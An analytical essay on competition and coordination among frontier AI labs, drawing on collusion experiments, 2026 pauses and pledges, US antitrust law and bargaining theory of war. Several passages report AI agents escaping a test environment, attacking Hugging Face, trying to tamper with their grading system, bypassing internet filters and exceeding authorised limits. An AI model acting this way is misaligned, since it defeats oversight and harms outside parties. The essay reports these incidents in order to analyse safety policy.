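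Trust may be the bigger difficulty. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of holding back, a firm with one rival can be 80% sure of restraint, but a firm with three can be only 51% sure that all of them will hold back. Additional players can make cooperation harder to sustain as an equilibrium, or they can make it riskier to rely on the others even when cooperation is still an equilibrium. Martinez-Martinez and Normann hold the first effect constant in their experiments to measure the second.

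Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001; journal version 2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion in markets with two firms, while markets with three tended to settle at the Nash equilibrium. Markets with four or five were never collusive and typically produced at least as much as in the equilibrium.

Later work mostly supports this, although the difference between three and four firms was uncertain for some time. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined the results of earlier experiments with two new ones involving 368 participants. It found less tacit collusion with three firms than with two, and even less with four.

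More time to learn doesn't seem to make larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated an experiment that lasted 1,200 periods. In the original, firms competed hard for the first 25 to 50 periods and then slowly became more collusive. Oechssler and colleagues found the same with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the equilibrium. Even with two firms, the early competitive phase could be long in the AI industry. If each period were a major model launch and a lab made six a year, it would last at least four years.

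At least five American companies build frontier models, so the results for four and five firms are more relevant to the industry than those for two. OpenAI and Anthropic might learn to hold back if they were the only two labs, but these experiments give little reason to expect a larger group to do so without an explicit agreement.

Talking can help competitors cooperate. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) let some participants communicate before setting prices and found strong evidence that this raised profits for any number of firms. Frontier labs can make public proposals and answer each other, which the participants in the AI race and most of the firms in the market experiments could not do. If talking works as well for labs, the market experiments without communication underestimate how well more than two labs could cooperate.

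### From a £2 prize to a frontier lab

Only the winner can suffer a setback in this game, which gives players a reason to hold back that real labs may not have. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays unsafe. A player that starts safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind. It earns 16.6 points in a nine-round race and cannot lose them. Had it played unsafe from the start, it would have tied, with an expected score of only 6.8 points.

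If the rival's setback wiped out both players, the one that stayed behind would keep its 16.6 points only one time in ten, for an expected 1.7 points. If joining the race added no danger, it would be worth 6.8 points, so the player should join. This is Tan's cancellation effect. People in the experiment were safe if they fell behind, but most of their moves were still unsafe. But players in a shared catastrophe might care what happened to everyone else, which Domingos and Han's design cannot measure.

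The stakes were also tiny. A winner that suffered a setback usually lost a little over £2, and nobody else was harmed. People may take risks with £2 that board members would not take with their company or their own lives. But a board also has investors who may reward a bold bet, and the experiments had no investors. The type of participant can matter too. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites work by Waichman and colleagues, who found more collusion with two firms than with three when participants could not communicate, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. *Tacit Collusion*, a review of market experiments, found little sign that journals had favoured positive results, but it warned that laboratory markets are only analogous to real ones.

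Unlike real labs, the players couldn't sign contracts or be fined by a regulator for breaking a rule, so their choices can't show how well enforced limits would work. But after every round, each player saw exactly what the other had done, how far it had got and how much risk it had taken on, which is information that real labs lack. People still chose the unsafe move more often than the safe one. Letting labs see each other's progress may be necessary for restraint, but it was not enough in this game.

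## What happened when labs held back, alone or together?

In the spring of 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and chose not to release it. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it had used the model for safety research instead and was wary of demonstrating capabilities in ways that would speed up the field. Unlike the players in the AI race experiments, Anthropic could not see its rival's moves. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March.

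Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude postponed the race by a few months at most, and it may have been expensive, since ChatGPT soon dominated the market for AI apps. Claude might not have done as well as ChatGPT even with a head start. Nobody outside Anthropic could check how good the model was, or whether the company also had commercial reasons to wait.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic responded by trying to lead rather than stay behind the frontier, while making safety something that labs compete over. Amodei calls this strategy the race to the top. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other labs can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that they copy its responsible practices to avoid losing recruits. He says a company almost always takes more interest in a practice after a few people name it as their reason for turning the company down and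 taking a job elsewhere.

There is some evidence that a lab can lead others to adopt stronger precautions by adopting them itself. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same promise that day. But Amodei admits that this strategy works best for a leading lab, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this a bad tradeoff if even the best lab's precautions are inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a lab in second place can still influence others to improve.

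Rivals will copy a practice if doing so hurts them less than losing recruits or customers would. A lab that admits evaluators gives up some staff time and some secrecy, while a lab that slows down falls behind its rivals. The race to the top therefore seems more likely to spread audits than limits on the pace of development.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. It used to include a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready, whatever rivals did. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

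In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a lab gains by slowing down alone only when it is clearly ahead. But the leading lab changes every few months, so the new condition may rarely be met. Rivals also lost a reason to believe that Anthropic would stop first.

In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. OpenAI answered that no single lab or company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think Anthropic's call was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start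 improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic risked little by making the offer, since its condition was so hard to meet.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back after losing control of its systems. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and they tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

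OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while it strengthened its controls, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac reports from those months. But OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its revenue grew strongly that quarter, so the pause doesn't seem to have hurt its sales.

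A second pause followed in late September. OpenAI said that an agent in training had bypassed its internet filters on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which the models used tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

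Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI still launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra that month. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

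So even the lab with less financial room could afford to stop training for weeks and withhold a finished model, though it kept selling throughout. On 29 September, just after the second pause began, OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products at its developer conference. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that while Altman was speaking, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. If that report is right, it took an attack on another company, rather than warnings from its own staff, to make OpenAI slow down.

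### The September essay and its replies

Some of the labs' employees called for joint restraint before their chief executives did. In July, senior staff at several labs signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

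On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for acting now because AI was helping to build its successors, which had sharply sped up progress since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps.

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
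2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he wrote that democracies must not slow down by more than their lead over China, which he has estimated is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. So the first two steps might not provide enough time, by his own estimates. He supports keeping advanced chips from China and making it harder to steal or copy American models, which could widen the lead. If the lead doesn't widen, the plan depends on the third step, which he expects to be the hardest.

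*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals replied within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them named a speed or a date.

Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Labs that did this would still be racing, and the monitoring lag would make it harder for them to see how far ahead their rivals were.

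Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had independently delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Delaying independently avoids any legal problem, but each lab must bear the losses from its own delay.

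The chief executives were under heavy pressure when they wrote. Coxon had just left Anthropic with a public warning, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI, and an election was 51 days away. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. The attack on Hugging Face had also given the executives new evidence of danger, so they may well have been sincere. But their statements are weak evidence of how they would act in a year with less pressure.

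### The charge that a slowdown serves the leaders

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. On this view, the labs would be acting like a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to compete less so they can all earn more.

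Karpf (2026) made a similar charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The state newspaper China Daily also criticized the plan, describing it as a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Both leading labs cut their prices between July and October, which is some evidence against a cartel. But labs could compete on the price of current models while agreeing to delay new ones. Karpf's point explains why Anthropic might want a slowdown, but not why OpenAI and xAI, which were behind it in business sales, agreed. They may have hoped to catch up. Trump objected that strong regulation would drive the labs "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted it for profit.

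The law Amodei later proposed would cover only frontier companies. That answers the complaint that the rules would crush ordinary start-ups, but a newcomer would have to comply as soon as it caught up with the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that only labs with large legal teams could afford such rules. Even if he is right, the rules might still make AI safer, though the labs' self-interest is a reason to have someone else write them.

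### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts apply one of two tests. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se, so a court will not ask whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to develop AI more slowly looks like a limit on output, so a court might reject it without considering the safety argument.

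In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a similar agreement that had been defended on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The justices held that even under the rule of reason, a court asks how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for society.

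The labs' best defence for a joint delay may be the doctrine of ancillary restraints. A court applies the rule of reason to a limit on competition if it is part of a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. The classic example is a baker who sells a bakery and promises the buyer not to open another next door.

Suppose two labs agree to test each other's models, and each promises not to release a model until the other has finished a three-week test. The labs could defend this delay as necessary for the testing, but they would struggle to defend a promise not to train any larger model for a year, because the testing doesn't require that.

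| What the labs do | Probable position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One lab slows down by itself | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Labs jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful, because the Supreme Court protects joint lobbying |
| Labs share information on threats or test each other's models | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Labs hold a model back until a joint test ends | Rule of reason, if the test needs the delay |
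| Labs agree to develop AI more slowly | Possibly illegal per se |

People who disagree about whether labs need an antitrust exemption are often talking about different rows of this table. Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, who used to run antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, say labs don't need one to work together on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins also considers joint testing lawful, but it calls the rule of reason a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026).

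Amodei asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start work on reassuring the public without waiting for an exemption, but he did not propose a joint limit on speed. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, and projects that notify the government would owe less in damages if they lost a case. A wider exemption looks unlikely, since Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

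On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as acceptance, and they cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules.

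The subscribers will have to show that the labs agreed to something. The September posts set no pace and no penalty for breaking it, and the labs went on launching models, so the posts are weak evidence of either an illegal pact or a slowdown. To get damages, the subscribers must also show that they lost something, which is hard while models improve and prices fall. Still, antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so the case may discourage the labs from turning general statements into a precise agreement.

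xAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to private arbitration. A federal judge refused to let it split off, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

Four non-profit groups filed a different lawsuit in a California state court on 12 November. They want a judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Four of these labs are also being sued in another court for agreeing to slow down.

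### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from breaking into other systems;
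- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump described it as "morally binding". It provides for no common auditor or standard way of testing, and it sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to have no effect on the race. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but the government gave them no protection from antitrust claims over anything they might agree to at those meetings.

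Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Zuckerberg welcomed it too, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord requires little of a company that wants to keep developing AI at its current pace, which may explain why people who disagreed about slowing down could all sign it. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

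### Evaluators, a delay and a proposed law

The first of Amodei's three steps has gone furthest. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models on terms similar to its employees', according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz objects that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything it promised, because protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive and inconvenient. Evaluators could help labs hold each other to a slower pace, but only if they are allowed to tell outsiders how fast a lab is moving.

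On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic needed the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay could last longer if the work went badly. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

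This is the clearest case in 2026 of a lab slowing down when no accident of its own had forced it to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Less than two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 4 Neon and claimed that it led a ranking of coding agents. The news did not frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But the only public evidence that training would otherwise have begun in November is Anthropic's own statement, and Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

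Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines that six more generations of Claude might lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Anthropic's rule would then add at most 84 days in total, while the law would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

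Amodei's proposed law would also let regulators block the training or release of a model whose capabilities had outpaced its safeguards. Labs bound by such a law would not need a pact with each other, which would avoid the antitrust problem, and no American lab would lose ground to another by slowing down first. Le Pogam objects that Amodei ignores the question of who would keep the regulator honest. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think the proposal is too weak and want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Democratic majority in the new Congress may be more willing to pass a law on AI development, but Trump could veto it.

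## Could two labs share power and keep to the bargain?

Anthropic can end its six-week delay whenever it likes and try to catch up if a rival has pulled ahead. A bargain to share power is harder to keep because it has to last for years, even as the labs' relative strength changes. A lab that accepts half the control of advanced AI when it is evenly matched with its rival may be able to take nearly all of it a year later.

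Political scientists know this difficulty from the study of war. Their explanation carries over to labs if "fighting" means abandoning the deal to race.

### Why rivals fight when fighting is costly

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars keep happening even though both sides lose something by fighting. Both would do better to agree in advance on whatever result the war would bring.

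Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs can either share a prize worth 1 or race for it. Each has a 50% chance of winning the race, but loses 0.1 from racing through wasted money and added danger. Racing is therefore worth 0.4 to each lab, and both prefer any split that gives Lab A between 0.4 and 0.6. The labs could still make a deal if one were stronger. If A had an 80% chance of winning, it would want at least 0.7 and Lab B at least 0.1, so A's share could be from 0.7 to 0.9.

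Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational rivals fight anyway. One is private information, because each side knows its own strength best and gains by exaggerating it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians underestimated Japan's forces, and Japan had no good way to correct them. Russia would not have believed an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. A lab with a strong unreleased model has similar trouble convincing its rivals, although outside evaluators could test the model and vouch for it.

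The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain but one of them will later have reason to break it.

Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, since two boards can't both have the final say over one AI system. Fearon replies that rivals could take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that commitment is again the real obstacle. If the two labs drew lots for the whole prize, each could expect 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it could expect from racing. But the lab that lost the draw would have nothing and could still expect 0.4 from racing, so it would race.

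### When one lab is about to pull ahead

Now suppose the prize lasts ten periods and is worth 1 in each. The winner of a race gets the prize for all remaining periods, and racing still lowers each lab's payoff by 0.1. Each lab has an even chance of winning a race today, but both know B's chance will fall to 20% after the first period, perhaps because A is about to open a huge data centre.

If B races now, it can expect half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9. If it waits, the most it can get from the first period is 1. Racing for the other nine periods would then be worth only 1.7 to B. If A dictates terms, as the rising side does in Fearon's model, it will offer B just that, for a total of 2.7. Even if B bargained well, it could get at most 1.9 from those nine periods, because A would not accept less than the 7.1 it could get by racing. B's total would then be at most 2.9.

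B therefore races at once, although an even split worth 5 to each lab would be better for both. To prevent this, A would gladly promise B the 4.9 it can get by racing. That would mean giving B the whole first period and 3.9 of the other nine, and keeping 5.1. But once A is stronger, it can get 7.1 by breaking the promise, and B knows that. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would like such a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising side became dominant.

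This can happen even if neither lab is malicious or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects an attack later.

The size of the shift matters a great deal.

**What B can get, by its chance of winning after the first period (invented numbers)**

| B's later chance of winning | B waits, A dictates terms | B waits, best terms A would keep to | B races now |
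|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 45% | 4.95 | 5.15 | 4.9 |
| 40% | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Powell's general condition is that a bargain breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more from one period to the next than peace saves. In the 20% case, A could secure 4.9 by racing now and 7.1 by racing later, an increase of 2.2, while avoiding a race saves only 0.2 in total. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause a preventive war.

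If racing is dangerous enough, the bargain may survive. Suppose that instead of costing 0.1, a race brings a chance of a disaster that destroys the whole prize for both labs. If B's odds fall to 20%, a deal can hold when the chance of disaster is at least 18%, provided A takes only what it could expect from racing and leaves B the rest. If A dictates terms, the chance must be at least 69%, because the danger also makes a later race worth less to B, so A can offer B less.

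A deal can also fail without any shift in strength, if breaking it first brings a large enough advantage. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but both prefer peace to a duel. The threat of retaliation cannot keep the peace, because the victim would be dead. In the one-period example, an even split fails if a surprise breach would raise a lab's chance of winning above 60%. Pacing differs mainly in that a cheated lab can still race to catch up.

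The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and describes the commitment problem as the greater of his two dangers. But labs, unlike states, can sign contracts that a court will enforce, at least while they remain weaker than the government behind the court.

### A pledge to share the winnings

A windfall clause is a pledge to share extreme profits. Tan, who credits the idea to O'Keefe and colleagues, calculates how much of the prize the loser would have to receive to close the suicide region, in which labs deploy at an expected loss because they fear coming second. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe, *D* each lab's loss from it and *I* the cost of deploying, the loser's share must be at least

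*qD*/(*I* + 2*qD*).

With the earlier numbers (a 20% chance, a loss of 100 and a cost of 4), that is 20/44, or about 45%. Neither lab would then rush to deploy unless the prize was worth at least 55, compared with a threshold of 5 if the winner kept everything. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the share has to be to one half. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because the harm from waiting too long is finite.

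He doesn't model whether the winner would pay, and payment falls due just when the winner is strongest. A court could probably make a merely rich winner pay, because it would still need banks, customers and electricity, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage would pay only if it wanted to.

A lab can also abandon a pledge to share its gains before there is anything to share. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns. Microsoft's share of future profits, for example, could not exceed 100 times its initial investment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap as a way to share the company's gains and to avoid an incentive to "capture value without bound". According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), investors put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a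 structure without caps. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to the conversion in October 2025.

OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison noticed that this clause appeared to end in April 2026.

In both cases the terms changed before they could take effect. But the cap was partly meant to benefit the public, which had no say when OpenAI needed money. A windfall contract between two labs would be harder to undo, because the lab expecting the money could refuse to release the other. It would be safer still for the labs to hand over part of the gains in advance, for example as shares, while neither knows which will win.

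### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger, according to the Charter, would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause was still in the Charter in June 2026.

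The clause would end the race at its most dangerous stage, but it depends on the lab that is falling behind to hold back, and that lab has the strongest reason to race. It also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". By the time OpenAI negotiated one, it would be the weaker side, and in the ten-period example the weaker side ends up with 2.7 if it waits. OpenAI would find it easier to keep to a version that fixed its share in advance, if the leader could be made to honour it.

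The trigger is also vague. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success. When two labs are only a few months apart, each may believe the other should assist it. Trust is low between the most obvious candidates, OpenAI and Anthropic. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames a "deep schism" between them for the race towards more powerful models.

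### Shared investors and mergers

An investor that owns part of two rival labs has less reason to want either to ruin the other. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27% and argues that such holdings align the labs' interests even without an agreement. Microsoft has also bought shares in Anthropic, and Google owns about 13.7% of Anthropic.

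These stakes are far too small to solve the commitment problem. Suppose Lab A owns part of Lab B in the ten-period example. If A keeps its promise after the first period, it gets 5.1, before counting its stake in B, and B gets 3.9. If A breaks the promise and races, A can expect 7.1 and B 1.7. A would have to own about 91% of B to do as well by keeping the promise as by breaking it. With 13.7%, A would get about 5.6 by keeping the promise and about 7.3 by breaking it.

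An investor with equal stakes in both labs would prefer peace, but only because a race wastes 0.2. It might also lack the votes to impose that preference. Anthropic's founders, for example, control most of the votes in their company.

A merger goes further than the other remedies two labs could adopt by themselves, because it is the only one that removes the shift in power instead of relying on the stronger side to ignore it. If B's owners hold half of the combined company, they no longer lose anything when what used to be A's data centre opens. But half the ownership doesn't guarantee half the control. Someone still has to run the AI, and whichever group gained a majority on the board could later push the other out, leaving it with dividends but no influence.

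Employees of a merged lab can also leave and start another, as a group of OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. Even if antitrust authorities allowed the two leading labs to merge, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs would still be in the race.

### Limits on computing power

If both labs have to stay within the same verified limit on computing, neither can pull far ahead by buying more chips. The bargain would hold if the limit kept B's later chance of winning at 45% instead of 20%. A also has a reason to accept the limit, because it can then give B enough to keep it from racing and still have 5.1 left. Without the limit, B races at once, and A can expect only 4.9.

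Such a limit has to take effect before the data centre opens and cover whatever makes one lab stronger. A lab might pull ahead with the same number of chips by finding better algorithms, especially if its AI does most of the research.

Monitoring alone doesn't help a lab that can see it is about to lose. Tan expects reliable verification to calm a race while both sides are far from deploying AGI, because the leader can take its time. Close to deployment, however, the follower would learn from it that the leader was almost ready, and might rush out an unsafe system. Tan calls this breakout instability and recommends combining verification with prize-sharing. Similarly, preventive war in Fearon's model happens partly because both sides agree about who is getting stronger.

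Computing power is also unusual because it is both part of the prize and a source of strength. Powell compares bargains of this kind to disputes over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. He recounts Fearon's surprising later result that rivals never fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly, because the stronger side can keep making demands that the weaker side slightly prefers to fighting. Bargaining can break down when a small concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in power.

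The more of the prize a fight would destroy, the larger the jump in power needed to guarantee one. In Powell's version, if a fight destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points when *d* is a fifth. Extra chips probably shift the balance between labs gradually. A stolen copy of a model's weights, or an AI that could disable a rival's computers, would be more like the mountain pass, shifting the balance suddenly. If A compensates B for falling behind, it would do better to give B chips than money, since chips would also slow B's decline.

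### Deterrence

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that rival states could deter each other from seizing control of advanced AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The same threat would keep two labs to their bargain only if the damage from sabotage would at least cancel the gain from betrayal. In the ten-period example, A gains 2 by breaking its promise, so B would have to be able to inflict at least that much damage, equal to the whole prize for two periods, even after A had become much stronger.

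A private lab has few lawful means of doing that. A lab that ordered an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be committing a crime. Some labs could make milder threats. SpaceX, for example, could refuse to renew its computing contract with Anthropic. A weaker lab could also threaten to publish its model weights, which would reduce the value of its rival's lead but also let anyone misuse the model. Because publishing the weights would harm everyone, the threat is hard to believe.

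Keeping a deterrent ready also costs money. Powell notes that a side may prefer to fight once if permanent deterrence costs more than eliminating the threat. With even odds of winning, sharing the ten-period prize equally is worth 5 to each lab, and racing is worth 4.9. Racing is therefore better if deterrence costs a lab more than 0.01 per period.

### An enforcer above both labs

Fearon's gunslingers could live in peace if the town had a good sheriff. Nobody can enforce agreements between states that way, but American labs are subject to courts, regulators and, as a last resort, the police. If a regulator could fine a lab or seize its chips, A would keep its promise in the example as long as the expected penalty was more than 2. If A thought it had only a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty itself would have to be more than 4.

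Outside enforcement is the most promising remedy, because the enforcer's strength doesn't depend on which lab is ahead. It works only if the enforcer remains stronger than both labs, knows what they are doing and is willing to act against either. Government support would also help with antitrust law, under which a court might refuse to uphold a private agreement to divide AI.

An enforcer may also favour one lab over the other. During the Pentagon dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI took over the deal within hours, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*. OpenAI claimed to have kept limits like Anthropic's, but it had accepted a phrase Anthropic had refused, which allowed the Pentagon "all lawful use". A government that wants AI for itself can turn two labs against each other,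 so neither should rely on it to judge their bargain neutrally. A court or an independent regulator might be more impartial, but the government could change the law they apply.

### Rivals left out of the deal

Two leading labs can find it easier to unite against other developers than to cooperate on other matters. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models in July 2026. Amodei argues that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but closed labs would also benefit from stricter scrutiny of open models, which are cutting into their sales. David Sacks called this potential regulatory capture.

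The alliance was narrow. OpenAI has an open model of its own, and a spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness". The two labs agreed about a risk from their competitors but disagreed about their own obligations, and they backed different versions of a safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's version would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

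An excluded rival can also break up a pact between two leaders. Suppose that any two of three labs can together take the whole prize, worth 1. If A and B agree to share it equally, C gets nothing. C can then offer A 0.6 to change sides, keeping 0.4 for itself. That leaves B with nothing, so B can offer C half. Any split can be broken this way, because at least one lab gets something, so the other two together get less than 1 and could both gain by excluding it.

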